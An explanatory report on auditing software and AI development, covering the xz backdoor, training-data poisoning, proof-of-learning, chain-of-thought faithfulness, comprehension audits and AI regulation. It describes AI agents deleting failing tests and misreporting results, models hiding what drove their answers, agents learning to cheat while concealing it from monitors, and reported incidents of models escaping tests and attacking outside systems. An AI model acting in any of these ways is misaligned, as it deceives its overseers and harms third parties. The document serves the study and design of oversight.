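Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, has done much better after years of work. van Baal-Ilić reported in 2025 that more than 95% of its next release was reproducible on the most common type of PC processor. In May 2026, Debian began to block new packages that its systems cannot reproduce and existing packages that stop being reproducible, according to *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026). Gevers later said that the team would allow some exceptions.

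A reproducible build helps users only if someone independent repeats it and the software that installs packages acts on the result. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few independent rebuilders exist.

### Signed packages that were malicious

Rebuilding can also start from the wrong source. In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on some Debian systems were using too much processing power. He traced the problem to a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that one part of the backdoor was in the released packages but not in the public source repository, so an auditor who read only the repository would have missed that part.

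The signatures on the packages were genuine. In a statement that Solar Designer (2024) reposted to a security mailing list, the original maintainer, Lasse Collin, said that a co-developer known as Jia Tan had created and signed the packages. Jia Tan had become a co-developer by making useful contributions to the project.

*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) points out that a reproducible build would not have helped, because everyone would have started from the same tampered package. An auditor needed to compare the package with the repository instead. But developers often add generated files to a release, so a mismatch was not suspicious in itself, and an auditor who investigated every mismatch would have spent most of their time on harmless ones. The researchers checked about 61 Debian packages and found that only 10 came from an automatic copy of the repository. For nine,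 they could not work out where the code had come from.

Better build records could reduce this problem. *Build*, from the industry framework Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), grades them by how hard they are to fake. At Level 1 a record exists and helps catch mistakes, but it is "trivial to bypass or forge". At Level 2 a hosted build service produces and signs the record, which protects against changes made after the build. At Level 3 the service must also prevent builds from affecting one another or accessing its signing keys.

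In May 2026 attackers got code into the automated build of TanStack, a set of tools for web developers, and published 84 malicious packages with valid signed records that correctly listed the repository, build service and procedure. The SANS Internet Storm Center classed the records as SLSA Level 3 and concluded that provenance no longer means a package is not malicious. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) disputes the level because one build could affect another, which Level 3 forbids. SLSA has an interest in defending its own scheme, but it agrees that a valid signature did not make the packages safe.

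A simpler record, the build's pass or fail status, would have given a warning. Both build runs that published the malicious packages failed because TanStack's own tests caught a problem, but by then the packages were already public. The usual tools for checking provenance don't check whether the build succeeded.

Even Level 3 would not have stopped xz's co-developer. SLSA acknowledges that its controls cannot directly protect users from a producer who intends harm.

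### Reading the training data and tracing its origin

A language model's nearest equivalent to source code is its training code and training data, and most of what the model learns comes from the data.

An auditor can read the data or search it for test questions, false information or descriptions of behaviour that the model should not have. This can work well, as it may have done for the successful teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise. The main difficulty is the amount of text. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. If 250 such documents were hidden among 100 million, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing one. Software can search all 100 million, but somebody has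 to specify what to look for.

Reading the data would not help an auditor detect traits that pass between models through ordinary-looking numbers. For these, the auditor has to find out who or what wrote each part of the data, when the company obtained it and how the company filtered it.

Records of origin are often poor. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for around 70% of them. The licence is one of the simplest facts to record, though its absence does not make a dataset dangerous.

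A correct record can also go out of date. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that the content at those addresses can change after the dataset's creators have checked it. Storing a hash of each file would reveal such changes, but it would also flag harmless ones, such as a resized picture.

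### Checking that a model was trained as claimed

A company could show an auditor a clean dataset and train its model on a different one. Training the model again could expose this, much as rebuilding a program can, but it would double the training cost. Even with the same data, retraining would rarely give identical weights, because small rounding differences between computer chips add up.

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a check that takes less computation, mainly to settle who had trained a model. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training and records which data was used in between. The verifier repeats the training for some of these intervals, starting from the saved copy, and checks that each result is close to the next saved copy.

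Suppose the training run is divided into 10,000 equal intervals and the auditor repeats 100 of them, chosen at random, which takes 1% of the original computation. If the company used undeclared data in 500 intervals, the auditor has a 99.4% chance of repeating at least one of them. If it used such data in only one interval, the chance is 1%. The company also has to store thousands of copies of the model and give the auditor its data and training code, which it may consider its most valuable secrets.

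Even an honest record can never be reproduced exactly, so the verifier has to accept small differences. Other researchers have since produced false records that passed. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud responded with additional checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). One relies on a model being temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. If a saved copy of the model shows no such advantage on the data the company says it used last, the record is probably false.

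Cryptography could remove the need to reveal the data or to accept approximate matches. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues describe a system that lets a developer prove it trained a model correctly on a particular dataset without disclosing the model or the dataset. Checking the proof takes a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for a model with 10 million parameters. Llama 3.3 is 7,000 times as large, and training such a model takes many steps, so the method was far too slow for commercial language models.

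All these schemes check whether the declared data produced the model. Somebody still has to judge whether the data was good, just as somebody has to review the source code of Wheeler's compilers.

### What agents record about their own work

If a company stores an AI agent's log where the agent cannot change it, an auditor can check the agent's account of its work against the log. For example, the bank's agent might report that all 400 tests passed, when the log shows that the agent first deleted three tests that had failed.

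Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning could explain why the bank's agent deleted the tests, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its decision. Reasoning can be unfaithful because it includes considerations that had no influence on the decision. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns that it can also leave out something that influenced the decision.

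Researchers test for omissions by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours a particular wrong answer. If the model then gives that answer, they check whether it acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier studies Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young tested open-weight models and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. The higher figure comes from a keyword search, so it may include cases where a model mentioned the hint without admitting that it relied on it.

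*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint led one of 12 models to the wrong answer. The reasoning and the answer diverged in 55% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. An auditor therefore needs the full reasoning as well as the answers, and cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another.

An agent's written reasoning can be useful evidence even if it is often incomplete. If an agent writes that it will delete the failing tests to get a pass, the auditor has good reason to check whether it did. The auditor learns much less from the absence of such a statement.

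Logs have gaps too. In *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026), Zhou and Yu describe an unusually thorough attempt to record AI-assisted research as it happened. Their software identified 398 sentences that appeared to make a claim, but 247 of them had no entry in the register of claims. The log of calls to AI models covered only sessions that had run, so nobody could count the failed, repeated or abandoned ones. An auditor would need to know about those to judge whether a good result was the best of many attempts. Zhou and Yu were observing their own work, and other teams may well keep worse records.

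### Rewarding an AI for steps that people approve

An auditor examines the steps to find out how a designer worked. Developers can also use people's judgements of those steps to train the designer. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argue for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They compare two ways to build an AI that advises on business decisions: rewarding it for decisions that later made money, or training it to make decisions that a well-informed supervisor would approve in advance.

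Their first argument for approval in advance is that results may come too late to learn from, as with a policy whose effects take 30 years to appear. The second is that a capable AI rewarded for results may find ways to make the results look good. They concede that training on results often wins in practice, because it usually scores best on the developer's chosen measure.

Some evidence suggests that judging the steps helps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), researchers trained models to pick the best of 500 solutions to a mathematics problem. The model trained on ratings of each step chose better than models trained only on whether whole solutions were right. One reason is that a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and checking only the answer rewards that reasoning too.

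A later version of the idea, described in *MONA* (2025), rewards each step with

reward = immediate result + overseer's estimate of how much the step helps later

The agent gets no extra reward if the step later proves useful in a way the overseer did not foresee, so it has little reason to learn plans the overseer cannot follow.

These methods may well produce better agents, but they change what an auditor can learn from the record. *Thoughts on process based supervision* describes having people audit a random selection of an AI's written steps and using their ratings to train it. After enough training, the steps will look good to the auditors partly because the AI has learned what auditors like. The steps are then no longer independent evidence, just as a test is no longer held out once a designer has used it to choose between versions.

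In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second model that read an agent's reasoning caught much more cheating than one that saw only the agent's actions. But when the researchers penalised the agent heavily for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A developer who wants to reward good steps should therefore keep some records, such as the log of commands, out of training.

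### Are good records worth having if the product is bad?

The main objection to auditing records is that a bad product can have flawless records. In Zhou and Yu's own project, all 167 claims in the register had evidence attached, but when they examined a random sample of 30, they judged the evidence sufficient for only 10. The malicious TanStack packages had valid signatures. Keeping records also costs money that the company could have spent on more tests.

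This is a strong objection to accepting records in place of tests, but a much weaker one to using records to decide what to test. Ordinary tests would probably miss the bank program's failure on negative interest rates, because so few tests include a negative rate. If the agent's log shows that it never tried one, the tester can try a few and will find the fault at once. Regulators used records in a similar way when they asked drug companies to work out from the manufacturing process which medicines to test for nitrosamines.

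Records also affect how much an auditor should trust a test result. If the log shows that the invoice-reading program, which scored 75%, was the best of 100 versions tested on the same invoices, the auditor knows to ask for a test on new ones.

The reply works best for honest mistakes. A dishonest designer can leave awkward entries out of a record, or fill it with harmless oddities that use up the auditor's time. Records that the designer could not alter are therefore more useful. An auditor should also reserve some tests for parts of the product where the records raise no concerns. Nothing in xz's signatures would have led anyone to examine remote logins, and Freund found the backdoor because those logins were slow.

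## Independent auditors, human understanding and current rules

An auditor can see from a log that the bank's agent deleted three failing tests, but has to ask people at the bank to find out whether anyone noticed or understood why. Some regulators already test people's understanding. In the United States, for example, people must pass an examination before they may operate a nuclear reactor.

The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 would do something similar for AI research. If the people responsible for a piece of AI-made work could not explain it to an independent auditor, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depends on it. The proposal is untested, and its grading rules are a first draft.

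### How a comprehension audit would work

The auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its code, documents and plans. Each audit would cover one contribution, such as a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for the whole contribution, even if AI agents made hundreds of changes to the code.

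1. Selection. The auditors pick contributions that are important or new, or where people seem to have stopped reading the code. They pick some at random to track trends.
2. Preparation. They study the code, experiments and decision records, and plan their questions without telling the contributors. They may use AI to learn about the work but must understand it well enough to run the interview themselves.
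3. Interview. The contributors get short notice of a meeting of about 90 minutes. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or to produce answers.
4. Grading. The team gets a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
5. Halt. After a failure, the company pauses the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including release to its own staff. The pause lasts until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw earlier releases.
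6. Appeal. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force meanwhile. The board relies mainly on the record of the original interview, because a second one would give the team time to study.

For each important part of the work, at least one contributor has to give an adequate answer, but no single person has to know everything. The standard is highest for the design, the code and the way the team worked, and somewhat lower for the results. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, which is sensible because no team in the industry could do so.

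Auditors would have time for only a small share of a company's work. The table shows how many randomly chosen audits they would need to find at least one failure. It uses the same detection formula as for product tests.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
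| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues call 17 audits a quarter a modest budget. That many audits would very probably expose a general loss of understanding across a company, the danger that concerns them most, but would be much less likely to expose a gap in one team. Even if all 17 teams passed, up to about 16% of the company's contributions could still fail if audited.

The auditors would therefore also look for signs of inattention. Bodkin and colleagues did this in 2,135 public code repositories from organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median amount of code from regular contributors nearly tripled. Excluding a few accounts that submit changes in bulk, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Yet people still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, the same share as before, so counting completed reviews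 alone would not have revealed the drop in comments. Fewer comments might partly reflect better code, so the figures justify a closer look but don't prove that reviewers have stopped understanding what they approve.

### A team that misunderstood its own program

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional audit of a five-person team. Claude Fable generated the case and the researchers edited it.

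The team has built a program, called a test harness, that tries many training settings, scores the resulting models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. The automatic tests passed, someone reviewed every change, and the reviews took a normal amount of time. The auditors chose the program because the team's output had tripled while review comments per line had fallen.

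The team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the leader replies that the program leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where the code does this, and a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished model could therefore beat finished ones on scores that nobody had measured. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

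A product test could also have found this fault, but only if the tester had thought to stop a run early. The auditor found it by following up an answer. An invented case cannot show how often real interviews would succeed, because its writer can put the fault where the questions lead.

### Cost, cramming and the limits of understanding

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to train the auditors and set up their access. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, a small burden for a leading AI company. Finding auditors may be harder, since they need to know as much as the people they interview, and most such experts already work for AI companies. A halt could also cost far more than the audit, especially just before a release.

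Contributors might cram for the interview. AI makes this easier, because a model that wrote the code can also write a good study guide to it. The short notice and follow-up questions should make cramming harder, and auditors can ask for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it. Cramming would still have some value, since a team that studies its own code may find mistakes in it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for their decisions. They expect the possibility of an audit to have a similar effect on teams.

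The more basic objection is that people can understand a system perfectly well and still make it unsafe. In a second fictional case, an engineer sees a strange test result, reruns the test and reports only the second result, which is normal. When the auditor asks why, the engineer admits to having no justification. The team still passes because the engineer understands what happened and recognises the mistake. The auditors recommend more rigour, but the flawed analysis does not stop the release.

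This rule makes sense because teams would have more reason to hide errors if they failed for every error of judgement. But it also means that a pass is only weak evidence that the product is safe. Bodkin and colleagues describe the audits as "an early warning and a safety brake", and want companies to use them alongside other checks.

A pilot might not show whether the audits work. If the auditors found no gaps, they could not tell from the pilot whether the staff understood their work or the interviews were bad at exposing ignorance.

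### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who can only send questions to a model cannot run a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues think such an audit would require roughly the second of the four assurance levels that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes for companies developing the most capable models.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
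|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across the company | Problems in anything they did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
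| 3. High | Years | All models and training data; any system, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus logs that reveal tampering, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

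Level 1 is mostly a product test, and auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. A typical conclusion would be that, in three weeks, they found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2 they repeat some of the company's own evaluations, compare its written rules with what staff do, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive. This would catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a well-planned fraud.

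In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the best current practice. They recommend it as a minimum for all such companies, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. They included level 4 partly because governments might one day need it to verify an agreement between countries that do not trust each other, such as the United States and China.

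A company that advertises an "independent audit" may therefore mean anything from three weeks of questions to years of inspection. Audits can also become outdated because companies often change their models, so Brundage and colleagues want every audit to list the conditions it depends on, and its conclusions to lapse when those conditions change.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, combine both kinds of check on more ordinary AI systems. They interview the people involved with a system and examine its data, models and results. They tried this method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing. The method revealed specific problems, and the six experts they consulted gave it some early support. But they did not try to establish that a better process leads to a better system, a link that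 the National Research Council found to be weak in aviation software.

### Can more data make up for less access?

Companies are reluctant to give auditors deep access, so it would be useful to know whether something else could substitute for it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors in three tasks. They varied how much of the audited model each network could access, how many of the model's answers it could use, and how large the network was, their measure of computing power.

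In the first task, the network estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. More answers and a larger network improved the estimates most, while access to the model's internals helped little. This makes sense because the difference is defined by the model's outputs.

In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. A network needed the values behind the answers to detect this. Given only the final yes-or-no answers, it did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had.

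The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. The score again measures how well the network ranks lies above honest replies, and random guessing would score 50%.

| What the auditing network had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal values | 90% |
| 100 transcripts, internal values from one layer of the model | 92% |
| 3,000 transcripts and internal values from one layer | 98% |

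Here, 30 times as much data almost made up for the lack of access. Access to more than one layer added very little. But when the networks were tested on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, the average score fell from 99% to 67%, even with the most data and access. For some kinds of lie, more access made the results worse, perhaps because the networks had learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

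These results suggest that an auditor should first decide what to look for and then negotiate for the access needed to find it. The results may not hold for other tasks, and the first two come only from very small models. Goyal and colleagues didn't vary access to training data, logs or documents, so their study can help auditors choose between product tests but doesn't measure how much a process audit would add.

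### Confidentiality and independence

Companies have secrets to protect. Even someone who can only ask a model questions may be able to extract some of its training data or train a cheaper copy on its answers, and a leak of the weights would be worse.

Companies in other industries already share secrets with outsiders. Before a merger, for example, they often let a small team study confidential documents in a closed environment and keep that team away from commercial decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as having auditors work at the AI company's offices or on devices the company monitors. The auditors need some secrecy too, so that the company cannot prepare its next model for their tests.

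A recent investigation shows how narrow an auditor's access can be. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could examine seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could not question the main model involved, which even a level 1 audit would normally allow.

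OpenAI has since started to bring in outside evaluators for longer periods. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Anthropic has made a similar promise, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has promised to let outside researchers test whether its staff understand their own work.

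A company could instead use its own auditors, who already have access. But outsiders tend not to trust internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the results (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025).

Outside auditors may not be fully independent either, since the company usually chooses and pays them. Paying them the same fee whatever they find is not enough, because they may still hope for more work or continued access. In other industries, auditors often count as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their income. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could always stay below such a limit, because there are few leading AI companies. Many people qualified to do the work also own shares in those companies.

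Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. From level 3 upwards, they recommend that someone other than the company pay for the audit. They also want a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. These measures would help, but a company that takes part voluntarily can still end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings. Bodkin and colleagues therefore think the strongest protection is mandatory audits by auditors the company does not choose.

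### What current rules examine, and when

Lawmakers have faced a similar choice between product and process with gene-edited crops. US policy has generally focused on a crop's properties, while EU law has focused on how it was made. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture decided not to regulate a mushroom edited to brown more slowly, because it contained no DNA from plant pests. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the same strict rules as other genetically modified organisms, although plants altered at random with radiation are exempt. The EU's approach has made developers pay for long safety assessments of small changes that could have arisen naturally. It is also hard to enforce, because testing a plant often can't show how it was changed. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for many of these plants. The American approach is cheaper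 for developers, but regulators may never look for an unintended change that the developer missed, and shoppers who care how a crop was made may never find out.

US federal policy on AI models also focuses on the product. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, because in June the government also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July. Thirty days is enough for a short level 1 audit but not for a level 2 audit, and the company's own staff may have been using the model for months before the government gets access.

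The EU's AI Act covers more of the process. According to Verma and colleagues, developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must manage risks, control data quality, write technical documentation and keep logs. Developers must also have the system assessed against these requirements before selling it in the EU, in some cases by an outside body. Like the FDA's draft guidance, the Act's requirements are stricter where a mistake would do more harm. But its list of high-risk uses does not include using AI to write training code inside an AI company.

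Companies that make general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT have separate duties, including documenting their models and assessing the risks of the most capable ones. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models itself and fining companies up to 3% of their yearly sales.

The first big dispute over these powers concerns models that were still being tested. It involves OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies.

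Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Both companies' agents reached real systems, though by escaping from a test and not as part of a planned trial. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU may have little power over the stage at which both incidents happened.

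California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a similar gap. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the Hugging Face breach under SB 53. The law does require large developers to send the state summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from internal use.

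OpenAI's own rules start earlier than any of these. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, sets separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model can operate tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but acknowledges that a full safety case, meaning a complete argument backed by evidence, is still an aspiration.

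| Rule | What it examines | When | Does it cover a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | The model | Up to 30 days before release | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents, risk management and the model | Mainly once the model is on the market | Disputed |
| California's incident reports | Critical safety incidents | After the incident | Not for incidents during evaluations |
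| OpenAI's internal reviews | The model and the evidence that it is safe | Before staff use and before release | Yes |

Only OpenAI's reviews clearly cover staff use from the beginning, and OpenAI wrote the rules for those reviews, applies them and can change them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require audits of leading AI companies, but it is not yet law.

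The timing matters most when one model helps build the next. Suppose a company's staff use a model for six months, and in that time it writes much of the training code for its successor. If the company then releases only the successor, the US framework would let the government test the successor for up to 30 days, but the government might never see the model that helped build it.
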